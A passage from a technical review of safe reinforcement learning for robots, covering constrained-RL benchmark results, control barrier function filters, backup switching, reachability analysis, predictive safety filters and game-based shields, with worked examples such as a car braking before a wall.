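Learning the multiplier meets the limit more often than using a fixed penalty, 96% against 50%, but it often reduces reward to do so. PPO-Lagrangian had the best safe return in only two settings. The reward rankings are not very reliable, though. On a task in which the robot pushes a block, changing one general PPO setting raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, enough to overtake FOCOPS. Tightening the budget from 25 to 15 also reduced PPO-Lagrangian's reward much more than loosening it to 35 increased it. With camera images in place of direct measurements, the constrained methods lost reward and still didn't reliably stay within the limit.

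Final scores also don't measure violations during training, which Tomilin and colleagues tracked for four of the methods. When a simulated humanoid had to walk below a speed limit, all four ended within budget, but three had exceeded it earlier. P3O's average excess over all of training was larger than the budget. FOCOPS never exceeded the budget, probably because it barely learned to walk. PPO-PID violated the budget less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either did, which supports the case for damping.

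Results on Safety Gymnasium, an older and widely used set of robot tasks, are similar. Belouadah and colleagues trained 12 methods on nine of its tasks with a cost limit of 25. On the task of driving a car to a goal, their own method, CSPO, had a return of 27.1 and a cost of 24.0. PPO-Lagrangian had 27.7 and 26.8, and CPO had 26.7 and 27.4. CPO finished over the limit on three of the four navigation tasks, with a cost of 33.3 on one of them, despite the theorem that every update nearly satisfies the limit. The training curves in *SteinGate* (2026) also show CPO's cost staying near or above the limit for long periods.

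CSPO finished training within the cost limit on all nine tasks, but it exceeded the limit during training. On the task of steering a point robot to a goal, it averaged 66 violations per run, against 112 for PPO-Lagrangian. Once over the limit, CSPO took about three epochs to recover and PPO-Lagrangian about seven. An epoch is 20,000 steps, so a typical PPO-Lagrangian violation lasted about 140,000 steps. That would be hard to accept on a machine that can break.

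Few papers report how many individual episodes violate the constraint, although that is closer to what a user of the machine would care about. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) does. On a car-driving task from Safety Gymnasium, its method, CCPO, still violated the constraint in 0.48% of episodes, or about one in 200, compared with 6.56% for a competing method with a somewhat higher return.

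## Filtering each action with a control barrier function

A safety filter tests every action, whereas a cost budget limits an average over many trips. In Wang's thesis, the certificate is a control barrier function (CBF), a function h of the state that is zero or positive on the safe set and negative outside it. At each step, the filter calculates how fast the proposed action would reduce h and changes the action if that rate is too high.

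Supporters of this design value it mainly because it separates safety from the task. The function h depends on the failure set and on how the machine moves, but not on the reward, so one certificate can serve a series of policies. For example, if a company retrains its delivery robots to save battery power, it can keep the old filter.

### The barrier condition

For a control-affine system, x' = f(x) + g(x)u, the chain rule gives the rate at which h changes:

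h' = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u

The term L_f h is the gradient of h multiplied by f, which is the rate of change when the action is zero. L_g h is the gradient multiplied by g. It has one entry for each component of the action, and each entry gives the effect of one unit of that component on h'. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, a tutorial, call h a CBF if

sup over allowed u of [L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u] ≥ −α(h(x))

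in every state of a region that contains the safe set. The "sup", or supremum, is the highest value that the allowed actions can reach, so in practice the condition asks for at least one action that keeps h from falling too fast. The designer chooses α, which can be any strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. A common choice is α(h) = ah, where a is a positive number. Far from the border, h is large and may fall quickly. On the border, α(h) is zero and h may not fall at all.

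The expression in brackets is linear in u, so its highest value lies at a corner of the set of allowed actions. *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Knoedler and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact to simplify its calculations. For a drone with four rotors, each with a minimum and a maximum thrust, a designer can check the condition in a given state by trying the 16 combinations of minimum and maximum thrusts.

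Suppose the controller always picks an action that satisfies the inequality, with α(h) = ah. Then h' ≥ −ah at all times, and therefore

h(t) ≥ h(0) e^(−at)

If h starts above zero, it can approach zero but never reach it. A system that starts on the border needs a separate argument. Nagumo proved in the 1940s that a set of this kind is invariant exactly when h' ≥ 0 everywhere on its border, and the barrier condition guarantees that inequality because α(0) = 0.

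Nagumo's theorem requires the gradient of h to be non-zero on the border. A robot driving at a wall at 1 metre per second shows why. If h = d³, where d is the robot's distance from the wall, then h' = −3d² = −3h^(2/3), and α(h) = 3h^(2/3) is a permitted choice. The barrier condition holds in every state up to the wall, yet the robot hits the wall. The gradient of d³ is zero at the wall, so h' is zero there even though the robot is still moving. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) proves the main theorem on CBFs without stating this requirement, although the proof depends on it. The 2019 tutorial adds the requirement.

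The controller must also be Lipschitz continuous, which means that a small change in the state changes the action by at most a proportional amount. This rules out sudden jumps in the action and ensures that the equations of motion have exactly one solution from each starting state.

If these requirements hold, any controller that satisfies the inequality keeps the system in the safe set. The tutorial also proves a converse. If some control law keeps a closed and bounded set invariant, and the gradient of h is non-zero on the set's border, then h satisfies the barrier condition on that set for some α. So the condition doesn't exclude any set of this kind that a controller can keep safe. If the condition also holds in a region outside the set, h rises there, so the controller brings the system back after a gust of wind or a modelling error has pushed it out.

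### A braking car

A car at distance x from a wall moves towards it at speed v ≥ 0. Its motion follows x' = −v and v' = u, where the acceleration u can be anything from −2 to 2 metres per second squared. The brakes are weaker than in the earlier example to keep the numbers simple.

The obvious barrier, the distance h = x, doesn't work here because its rate of change, h' = −v, doesn't contain u. With α(h) = h, the barrier condition becomes v ≤ x, which is true for every action or for none. At a speed of 2 and a distance of 3, the filter would allow full throttle. At a distance of 1, it would reject every action, even full braking, which would still stop the car in time. This h has relative degree two, which means that u first appears in its second derivative. Most limits on a robot's position have the same problem, since a motor's force changes the speed first and the position only later.

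The margin from the earlier car example, distance minus stopping distance, solves the problem. With these weaker brakes, it becomes

h = x − v²/4

Then h' = −v − (v/2)u, so L_f h is −v and L_g h is −v/2. Under full braking, u is −2 and h' is zero, which satisfies the barrier condition in every state with h ≥ 0, whatever α the designer chose.

This barrier assumes the car brakes as hard as it can, so if h falls below zero, full braking only stops h from falling further. A designer can make recovery possible by assuming weaker brakes than the car has. With h = x − v²/3, which assumes braking at 1.5 metres per second squared, full braking raises h at the rate v/3.

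The car also shows why the action must not jump. When it stands still with its bumper against the wall, both v and h are zero, h' is zero for every u, and the condition permits full throttle. Once the car moves, the condition requires full braking. No Lipschitz controller can switch like this, so the theorem doesn't cover this case. A car that starts with h above zero never reaches that state, because of the exponential bound.

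The tutorial by Ames and colleagues gives a general way to construct such a barrier. The designer picks an evasive manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving, and defines h as the smallest safety margin the system would have during the manoeuvre if it began now. For the car, the manoeuvre is full braking, the margin is the distance to the wall, and h is x − v²/4. Most systems have no such simple formula, so a computer has to simulate the manoeuvre and estimate the gradient of h numerically, which takes a lot of computation when the state has many dimensions. If the equations of motion are polynomials, sum-of-squares programming can search for h automatically. Other researchers train a neural network to serve as h and then have to prove that it satisfies the condition everywhere.

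Another approach, which the tutorial calls an exponential CBF, keeps h = x and limits a combination of the distance and its derivatives. For the car, one version is u ≤ x − 2v, which keeps the car safe if it starts with v ≤ x and its brakes have no limit. But at a distance of 5 and a speed of 5, the rule requires a deceleration of at least 5, and the car can manage only 2. Its stopping distance is 6.25 metres, so it will hit the wall even though it started with v ≤ x. The 2016 paper by Ames and colleagues describes how to design barriers for systems with high relative degree and limited actions as an open question.

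### The nearest safe action

Once the designer has h, the filter looks for the safe action closest to the policy's proposal, u_RL, by solving

minimise ½‖u − u_RL‖² subject to L_f h + L_g h·u ≥ −α(h)

This is a quadratic program, which has a squared objective and linear constraints, including the limits on the action. Computers solve small quadratic programs very quickly. According to Ames and colleagues, related controllers have run 200 to 1,000 times a second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale-model cars.

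With a single barrier and no active limits on the action, the filter doesn't even need a solver. Define

c = L_f h + L_g h·u_RL + α(h)

If c is zero or positive, the proposal already satisfies the condition and the filter passes it on. If c is negative, the filter must add a change δ with L_g h·δ ≥ −c. That product is at most ‖L_g h‖ ‖δ‖, and it reaches this maximum when δ points in the same direction as L_g h. The shortest sufficient change therefore points along L_g h and has length −c/‖L_g h‖, which gives

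u* = u_RL + max(0, −c)·(L_g h)ᵀ/‖L_g h‖²

Suppose the car is travelling at 2 metres per second, α(h) = h, and the policy proposes an acceleration of 1.5. At 3 metres from the wall, h is 3 − 1 = 2, L_f h is −2 and L_g h is −1. So c = −2 − 1.5 + 2 = −1.5, and the filter reduces the acceleration by 1.5, to zero. The same calculation at other distances gives:

| Distance x | h | c | Executed action u* |
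|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −3 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −3.5 | −2 |

At this speed, the filter caps the acceleration at h − 2. It starts to intervene 4.5 metres from the wall and cuts the acceleration further as the distance shrinks. It never requires more braking than the brakes can deliver, since the cap stays at −2 or above as long as h isn't negative.

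When the action has several components, the filter changes only the part that affects h. For example, suppose a robot controls its velocity directly and is half a metre from a wall. The policy outputs a velocity of 1 metre per second along the wall and 2 metres per second towards it. If h is the distance to the wall and α(h) = h, the filter keeps the speed along the wall at 1 metre per second and cuts the speed towards it to 0.5.

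The formula divides by ‖L_g h‖², so it is undefined where L_g h is zero and the action has no immediate effect on h. In those states, the barrier condition must hold whatever the action is. *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) uses the same projection with a learned Lyapunov function in place of h. It shows that for a robot arm with n joints, such states generally form a surface with at most n fewer dimensions than the state space, rather than isolated points. For the braking car, they are the states with v = 0, where L_f h is also zero and the condition holds.

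### Trading caution against speed

The choice of α changes how the machine behaves inside the safe set, but not the safe set itself. With α(h) = ah, the filter caps the car's acceleration at ah − 2 when the car is travelling at 2 metres per second. If a is 0.2, the filter begins to reduce the proposed acceleration of 1.5 when the car is 18.5 metres from the wall. If a is 1, it begins at 4.5 metres, and if a is 5, at 1.7 metres. At 1 metre, all three settings produce full braking.

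If the policy keeps requesting more speed than the filter allows, h shrinks in proportion to e^(−at). The car then loses about 18% of its remaining margin each second when a is 0.2, 63% when a is 1, and more than 99% when a is 5. A low value makes the approach slow and gentle, whereas a high value leaves the policy unrestricted until the last moment, when the car must brake hard. Both are safe in the ideal model, but on a real machine a high value leaves less time to correct a late or slightly wrong action.

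Older definitions did not include this choice. When Wieland and Allgöwer introduced the term "control barrier function" in 2007, they required h' ≥ 0, which amounts to setting a to zero. Applied throughout the safe set, that rule would force the car to brake fully whenever it was moving, even a kilometre from the wall. In 2014, Ames and his co-authors relaxed the rule to let h fall, but more slowly near the border of the safe set.

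The filter can also trap a robot, which weakens the claim that safety and the task are separate. Suppose the velocity-controlled robot's policy always heads straight for a goal on the far side of a long wall. The filter removes the part of the velocity that points into the wall, so the robot slides along to the point nearest the goal and stays there. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, explain that a filter can create such resting points even when the unfiltered controller would reach the goal from every starting state. Some of these points attract the robot from a whole region of starting states. Chen and colleagues reduce the problem by using simulated runs to tune the original controller together with the filter's measure of distance between actions and the slope of α, so the team that designs the policy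 may need to know about the filter. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, list deadlock among the open problems of barrier filters, along with optimization programs that have no solution.

### Projection, replacement and masking

Projection is only one way to correct a policy. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues reviewed 47 papers with hard safety guarantees in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and sorted them by how they change the action. In the car example, when the car is 3 metres from the wall and moving at 2 metres per second, the safe actions run from −2 to 0, but the policy proposes 1.5.

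- **Projection** returns 0, the nearest safe action. It needs a measure of distance between actions, which may not exist if they are separate options such as "turn left" and "wait".
- **Replacement** discards the proposal. A fallback policy would return −2, full braking. Some designs instead pick a safe action at random, which here would average −1. Replacement with a fallback is the only option when there is too little time to compute the whole safe action set.
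- **Masking** stops the policy from choosing an unsafe action in the first place. If the car had only the five actions −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with probabilities of 10%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 30%, the mask would remove the last two and rescale the others to 25%, 25% and 50%.

Masking is harder when the actions form a continuous range. Krasowski and colleagues shrink the full range to fit the safe one. For the car, this would turn the proposed 1.5 into −0.25, but it would also turn a safe −1 into −1.5. Their version requires the two ranges to be boxes with the same centre, which can exclude many safe actions.

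The three methods also differ in which actions the robot tries during training. Projection moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe action set, so the robot tries actions on the edge far more often than those inside. A fallback policy likewise makes the robot try the fallback action disproportionately often, while random replacement spreads the robot's attempts evenly over the safe set.

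Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on a simulated drone that moved in a vertical plane and had to hover. They used five reinforcement learning algorithms and repeated each run with ten random seeds. All three methods kept the drone safe throughout, whereas the unfiltered algorithms still broke the limits after training had levelled off. Random replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened less often than projection. The result for masking may partly reflect the restriction to boxes with a common centre. Other comparisons in their review are mixed. Masking learned slightly faster than projection in one driving study but reached the goal less often than projection in another, possibly because it had only three actions to choose from.

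Replacement may also be better when the model is uncertain. Projection picks the nearest safe action, which only just satisfies the condition, so a small error in the model can make it unsafe. Fisac and colleagues argued in 2019 that the action that takes the system furthest from danger works better than projection in uncertain real environments. Projection became the standard choice for barrier filters because it interferes less with the task.

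### From cruise control to reinforcement learning

Barrier filters were first used with ordinary controllers. The 2014 conference paper by Ames and colleagues dealt with adaptive cruise control, which holds a car at a chosen speed but slows it down behind other traffic. The 2016 paper by Ames and colleagues extends that work. Its controller treats the chosen speed as a soft goal, which it may give up, and the distance to the car in front as a hard limit. The distance in metres must be at least 1.8 times the speed in metres per second, roughly the drivers' rule of "half the speedometer".

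In one simulation, the car began 150 metres behind another travelling at 10 metres per second. It sped up to its target speed of 22 metres per second, then slowed to match the car in front, and it kept the required distance throughout. But it exceeded normal comfort limits on acceleration and braking, because the first barrier did not account for any limit on wheel force. The paper therefore derives a second barrier from the distance that the car needs to slow down within those comfort limits. Similarly, a lane-keeping barrier keeps the car within 0.9 metres of the centre of its lane by comparing the remaining room with the distance needed to stop its sideways motion.

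The first version, in 2014, used a function that grows to infinity at the border of the safe set. Later work favours an h that falls to zero there, because h is then still defined if the system leaves the set. Researchers have since applied CBFs to walking robots, drones and groups of robots, and *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes their use on an F-16 jet. One of its authors runs 3Laws, which develops robot safety technology from the same theory.

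Nothing in the quadratic program depends on where the proposed action comes from, so a neural network can take the place of the cruise controller. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, present the first algorithm to combine a barrier filter with model-free reinforcement learning in this way. An untrained policy picks its actions partly at random, so it isn't a Lipschitz controller, and the continuous-time theorem doesn't apply directly. Cheng and colleagues use a condition for separate time steps instead:

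h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) h(current state)

The number η lies between 0 and 1 and plays the role of a. If η = 0.1, h may lose at most a tenth of its value in one step. The condition requires no assumption about how the policy chooses its actions.

Their algorithm also allows for a poor model. It starts from rough equations of motion and estimates the missing part from data with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives both a prediction and a margin of error. At each step:

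1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The filter predicts the next state and assumes the worst value of h within the margin of error.
3. The quadratic program finds the smallest correction that satisfies the condition. If no allowed action does, it accepts a violation but makes it as small as possible.
4. The machine carries out the corrected action, and the algorithm records the result.

After each episode, the algorithm updates the policy and the Gaussian process. As the margin of error shrinks, the filter becomes less conservative. If the quadratic program can always satisfy the condition, the theorem guarantees that the system stays in the safe set with probability 1 − δ, where δ depends on the width of the margin. A margin of two standard deviations corresponds to about 95% confidence in each prediction, but confidence in the whole run can be much lower, because the prediction has to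 be right at every step that matters. If each of 100 predictions had an independent 5% chance of falling outside its margin, all 100 would be right less than 1% of the time, though a single wrong prediction wouldn't necessarily lead to a failure.

Cheng and colleagues tested the filter in simulation with two standard learning algorithms, TRPO and DDPG. In the first task, a pendulum had to stay within 1 radian of upright, and the filter's initial model overstated the pendulum's mass and length by 40% each. The filtered pendulum never left the permitted range, even during training. Under the first policy, it leaned near the edge of the range, where the filter held it up. By the end of training, the policy balanced the pendulum and the filter no longer intervened. Without the filter, both algorithms let the pendulum go far outside the range while they learned.

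In the second task, the policy drove the fourth of five cars in a line and tried to save fuel in heavy traffic. The filter enforced a minimum gap of 2 metres. Neither algorithm broke this limit with the filter, but almost all trials without it had collisions, even late in training. DDPG never learned to drive well, with or without the filter, but the filtered version still kept its distance. That is good evidence for the supporters' main claim, because the filter protected the car from a policy that had failed to learn. TRPO also learned faster with the filter.

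Both tasks are small, and Cheng and colleagues considered only barriers that are linear in the state, so they did not test a safe set with a curved border, like the braking car's. They also assumed they were given a valid safe set. If the set is wrong, the system can reach a state where no allowed action keeps it safe, and the filter can only limit how far it strays.

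## Filters built from reachable sets, look-ahead plans and finite models

A barrier filter needs a valid function h, and for many robots nobody knows how to construct one. Other filters certify safety by computing the safe set numerically, planning an escape route at every step, or solving a game on a finite model of the system.

Hsu and colleagues show that each of these filters has a fallback policy that can keep the system safe from at least some states. A monitor checks whether the fallback could still do so after the proposed action, and an intervention rule changes any action that fails the check. Safety again follows by induction. If the fallback passes the check in the first state, every executed action keeps it available, though the machine may never use it. Even a barrier filter has an implicit fallback, the action that makes h rise fastest.

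### Switching to a trusted backup

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and his colleagues developed Simplex, an early design of this kind, so that engineers could try new control software on a running machine. An advanced but unverified controller normally drives the machine. Simplex switches to a simple, well-tested controller when the machine nears the edge of the region from which that controller can recover. A person can also take the place of the unverified controller. In May 2016, an automatic ground-collision avoidance system pulled an F-16 out of a dive after its pilot lost consciousness.

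The main argument for this design is that engineers have to verify only the backup, which can be much simpler than the policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a linear backup controller to protect a neural policy. At each step, the filter predicts the result of taking the proposed action once and then following the backup for up to N steps. It accepts the action if the prediction shows the machine avoiding failure and reaching a small set of states where the backup can keep it forever.

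For the braking car, the backup is full braking and the small set is the parked positions. If the brakes slow the car by 2 metres per second squared and the prediction covers two seconds, the car can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 4 metres per second or less. The filter therefore imposes that speed limit even on an empty road. A longer prediction raises the limit but takes more computation. Goodall and Belardinelli report that there is usually a point beyond which a longer prediction makes no significant difference.

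Like the barrier filter of Cheng and colleagues, their filter predicts the next state with a Gaussian process, so the risk of a wrong prediction adds up over the run. The safety proof also assumes that the designer already has the backup controller and a set that that controller keeps invariant.

Sometimes the backup is easy to find, as when a robot can simply stop. Hsu and colleagues describe a robot in an unmapped but static building that rejects any action after which it could not stop within the space it has already seen to be free. The robot needs only reliable brakes and sensors that never mark an obstacle as free space. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that a switching filter needs enough lead time to cover delays in sensing and switching. It also needs rules for returning control to the learned controller without constant switching.

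A fixed backup limits the safe set. If a car's backup can only brake, the filter must reject some approaches to an obstacle that would be safe if the backup could also swerve.

### Computing the largest safe set

Reachability analysis replaces the hand-designed backup with the best one possible. The designer chooses a margin g(x), such as the distance to the nearest failure state, which is negative inside the failure set. The safety value function V(x) is the smallest margin the system will meet if the controller acts as safely as possible and the disturbance w does its worst. A computer finds it by working backwards from a final step H:

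V_H(x) = g(x)

V_k(x) = min { g(x), max over u of [ min over w of V_{k+1}(next state) ] }

The second line means that the smallest margin from now on is either the present margin or the smallest one still to come. Suppose, as a toy example, that a car's distance from a wall and its speed are whole numbers. In each step, the driver changes the speed by −1, 0 or 1, and the car then moves towards the wall by a distance equal to its new speed. At distance 2 and speed 3, the margin is 2. With one step of look-ahead, the best action is to brake, which takes the car to distance 0, so the value falls to 0. With two steps, the car overshoots the wall by 1, and the value falls to −1. The value stays at −1 because the car stops on the next step. From distance 3 at the same speed, the car can stop just at the wall, and the value settles at 0.

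V usually stops changing after enough steps, and the states with V ≥ 0 then form the largest control-invariant safe set.

1. If V(x) ≥ 0, both terms in the minimum are at least zero. The first means that x is not a failure state. The second means that some action leads to a state with V ≥ 0 under every disturbance. The set is therefore safe and control-invariant.
2. Let S be any other control-invariant set without failure states. The margin g is at least zero everywhere in S, so V_H is too. If V_{k+1} is at least zero in S, then so is V_k, because from each state in S some action keeps the system in S. Working backwards, V ≥ 0 throughout S, so the set with V ≥ 0 contains S.

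In continuous time, and without disturbances, the recursion becomes a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, which Choi, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Learning of Safety Certificates*, write in the form

min { g(x) − V(x,t), ∂V/∂t + max over u of ∇V·x' } = 0, with V(x,0) = g(x)

and solve backwards from t = 0. For the braking car with the distance as its margin, the solution is x − v²/4, which is the barrier function from the previous section. If a disturbance may weaken the brakes to 1.5 metres per second squared, it becomes x − v²/3.

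The filter passes an action if V stays at or above zero under the worst disturbance, and otherwise takes the action that maximises V. Given the model and the bound on disturbances, no filter with the same guarantee can give the policy more freedom. With reachability, the designer also doesn't have to guess a barrier or a backup.

The difficulty is the amount of computation, because the usual method stores V on a grid. With 100 points along each axis, four state variables need 100 million values and six need a trillion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous variables, but a drone's position, orientation and velocities take 12.

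Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate V. Some networks learn only from whether an action led to failure, which is slow and requires many failures. Learning from the margin g works better because near misses also provide information. But a network's estimate has no guarantee, and if it is too high anywhere, the filter may allow an action that leads to failure.

Choi and colleagues give two ways to check a learned value function for tasks where a system must reach a target and avoid failure. The first simulates the learned policy for a limited time, then calculates a lower bound on the true value from limits on how fast the system can diverge from the simulation. The second solves a series of convex optimisation problems to test whether the system reaches the target under the worst disturbance. Both can run in real time around the current state. They are conservative by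 design, so they reject some safe states, and the learned policy may do badly in states unlike its training data.

### Planning an escape at every step

A predictive filter doesn't compute a large safe set in advance. It looks for one safe route from wherever the system is now. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, adapt model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps, carries out the first and plans again. At each step, their filter chooses a sequence of actions u₀, …, u_{N−1} that minimises

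‖u_RL − u₀‖

where u_RL is the policy's proposal. The plan must satisfy three conditions:

- The planned states follow the model, starting from the current state.
- Every planned state and action stays within its limits.
- The last state lies in a terminal set, from which a known controller can keep the system safe for ever.

The objective depends only on the plan's first action, so the later actions can be as inefficient as necessary to keep the system safe. If at least one safe plan begins with the proposed action, the filter passes that action unchanged.

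The filter has to find such a plan only once, in the first state. Suppose it found one at the previous step and executed its first action, u₀. If the model is exact, the system is now in the second state of that plan, and the remaining N − 1 actions still lead safely to the terminal set. If the terminal controller also keeps the system inside that set, adding one of its actions at the end makes a new N-step plan. By induction, a full plan exists at every later step, which control engineers call recursive feasibility.

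Wabersich and Zeilinger allow terminal sets that the system may leave temporarily, as long as it remains safe. A full N-step plan may then not exist, so their filter tries planning over N − 1 steps, then N − 2, and so on. It can always follow the rest of the old plan. If it never finds a new N-step plan, the system reaches the terminal set and the terminal controller takes over.

One test of the filter used a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging to upright without passing 185 degrees, which is 5 degrees beyond upright. The terminal set contained states in which the pendulum moved slowly within 30 degrees of the bottom, where the terminal controller applies no torque. The filter planned 20 steps ahead with a model learned from data. After eight episodes, or about 30 seconds of experience, the pendulum had reached the top without breaking a limit, and the filter intervened less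 as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learner broke the limits.

A learned model is not exact, so the system won't follow its planned path precisely. The filter therefore tightens the limits along the plan to leave room for later corrections. With the settings in the pendulum test, it cuts each limit by 2% after one step and shrinks the terminal set by 38% after 20 steps. It also plans only through states where the model's error is probably small. The safety guarantee then holds with a chosen probability, provided the error stays within a sufficiently small bound.

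If the error exceeds the bound, the filter may find no plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations can cause this. They add a second optimisation problem that penalises constraint violations rather than forbidding them, so it always has a solution. This solution steers the system back to states from which the original filter works.

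A predictive filter can produce a large safe set from a tiny terminal set, because the safe set includes every state from which some plan reaches the terminal set in N steps. The plan can also be different each time, whereas a fixed backup always makes the same manoeuvre. However, the filter must solve a sizeable optimisation problem within every control cycle.

### Learned predictive filters

Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) try to remove the need for a hand-built model in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*. They use an ensemble of neural networks, each of which predicts the next state and the size of the random noise. The filter computes a certainty score by dividing the variance of the noise by the sum of that variance and the variance between the networks' predictions. For example, if the noise has a variance of 0.04 and the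 predictions differ with a variance of 0.01, the score is 0.04/0.05 = 0.8. The filter plans only through states and actions whose score is above a threshold, and surrounds each plan with a tube that must contain every possible outcome.

The proof that the tube is wide enough assumes that the networks have negligible bias wherever their predictions agree. This is a strong assumption, because networks trained on the same data can make the same errors. Frauenknecht and colleagues tested a simplified version of the filter. They report that exploration was much safer than with earlier neural predictive filters, and that performance was about the same as with standard model-based learning.

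Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, learn the filter itself. For a linear system, a predictive filter is a quadratic program whose constraints depend on the equations of motion. Yin and colleagues keep the form of the program but use reinforcement learning to set the numbers in the constraints, penalizing violations and unnecessary changes to the action. The solver runs for a small, fixed number of steps, typically ten.

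The learned filter was tested on a simulated cart that balances a pole while noise disturbs the proposed actions. At the highest noise level, it never broke the limits in 100 episodes, while a plain neural network trained as a filter broke them in 9.6% of steps. An ordinary predictive filter failed because its solver found no plan. The learned filter needed about 60,000 arithmetic operations per step, compared with 2.2 million for the ordinary predictive filter.

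In one tracking test, violations occurred in 68% of steps with the ordinary filter and 23% with no filter. Yin and colleagues blame short-sighted planning. With an exact model and a valid terminal set, however, recursive feasibility guarantees that a filter that has found one safe plan can always find another. Their ordinary filter used a linear approximation of the cart, which probably explains part of the result. But the filter also failed on a linear system, so the approximation can't be the only cause.

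Yin and colleagues also offer a test that can certify the learned filter after training. The test requires the true equations of motion, which must be linear, and a solver that runs until it converges, so it doesn't cover the nonlinear cart or a filter that stops after ten solver steps.

### Solving a game on a finite model

Shields come from formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with proving programs correct. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) treats safety as a game between the controller and its environment. The designer provides a safety rule and an abstraction, a finite model that must include everything the real environment could do but can leave out details irrelevant to safety.

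Their example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and up to 1 litre flows out each second whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The learner tries to save energy without knowing how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

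The game combines the water level with a record of how long the valve has kept its setting, and has 602 states. To solve it, the computer starts with all the states that obey the rule. It then removes every state from which the environment can force the game out of the remaining set, whatever the controller does. It repeats this until nothing changes, which must happen because the number of states is finite. The states that remain are the winning region, and the shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to keep the game in it. This is the reachability calculation with only two values, safe and unsafe.

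The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres could flow in and none out. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because 3 litres could leave while the valve is closed.

A shield can therefore enforce rules about sequences of events as well as limits on the present state. The computation it requires depends on the abstraction, so a complicated system with a simple safety rule may need only a small game. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, forbidding an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could later force a violation. A cruder abstraction fits more environments, so the shield forbids more actions. The guarantee no longer applies if the real tank can fill faster than the abstraction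 allows, for example at 3 litres per second.

This game uses the worst case for anything the model leaves open. If every action has some chance of failure, no action is safe in this sense, so other shields use probabilities. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes models that list only the possible transitions from models that give each transition an interval of probabilities, which data can narrow.

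*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds a shield from such a model. The designer sets a limit on the total probability of a violation, and the shield tracks how much of it is left. Suppose 5% is left and the policy proposes an action that, according to the data, has a 2% to 4% chance of causing an immediate violation. If it doesn't cause one, it leads to a state from which the remaining risk is 1%. The worst-case risk is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.01, or 4.96%, so the shield allows the action.

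With less data, if the interval runs from 1% to 8%, the worst-case risk is 8.92%, which is over the budget. The shield then lets the policy take the action only some of the time. If the alternative is an action with a risk of 1%, choosing between the two with equal probability lowers the worst-case risk to 4.96%.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield allows exactly the policies that are safe under the worst probabilities in the model. The result holds for the real system with the same confidence as the intervals. In their experiments, shields that used single estimates of the probabilities could violate the safety requirement, while their shield met it and allowed higher returns as the amount of data grew.

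### Knowledge, computation and smoothness

The designs require different kinds of knowledge and do their main calculations at different times.

| Filter | What the designer must supply | Work in advance | Work at each step | Safe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | Equations of motion and a valid h | Finding h | A small quadratic program | Whatever h describes |
| Reachability | Equations of motion and a bound on disturbances | Solving for V, exponential in the number of variables | Looking up V | The largest possible, apart from grid error |
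| Predictive filter | A model, an error bound and a terminal set | Finding the terminal set and how far to tighten the limits | Optimising a whole plan | States with a safe plan of N steps |
| Shield | A finite model that covers all possible behaviour | Solving the game | Looking up the allowed actions | The largest for that model |
| Backup switching | A model, a backup and a set it keeps invariant | Verifying the backup | Predicting one manoeuvre | States from which that backup recovers in N steps |

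Reachability is usually the best choice for a system with few variables, because the heavy calculation is done only once and yields the largest safe set. For larger systems, designers must often choose between a smaller safe set and a heavier load on the machine's computer. *A Scalable Safety Critical Control Framework for Nonlinear Systems* likewise notes that computing invariant sets scales badly and that predictive control requires a lot of computation during operation. Shields suit naturally discrete problems, such as controlling valves and traffic lights.

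The filters also differ in how smoothly they intervene. Suppose the braking car is 1.3 metres from the wall at 2 metres per second, so that V is 0.3, the policy keeps proposing an acceleration of 1.5, and each filter acts ten times a second. A barrier filter with α(h) = h would already have been slowing the car, and now allows an acceleration of at most −1.7. A reachability filter that switches to the safest action brakes fully for two steps, lets the car accelerate for one, and then brakes again until the car stops less than a centimetre from the wall. Hsu and colleagues call this behaviour chatter.

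A predictive filter with a long enough horizon picks 0.93, the action closest to the controller's proposal that still lets the car stay safe. Making the smallest correction can require a larger one later. In this case, it uses up the entire margin, so the car must brake fully from the next step on.

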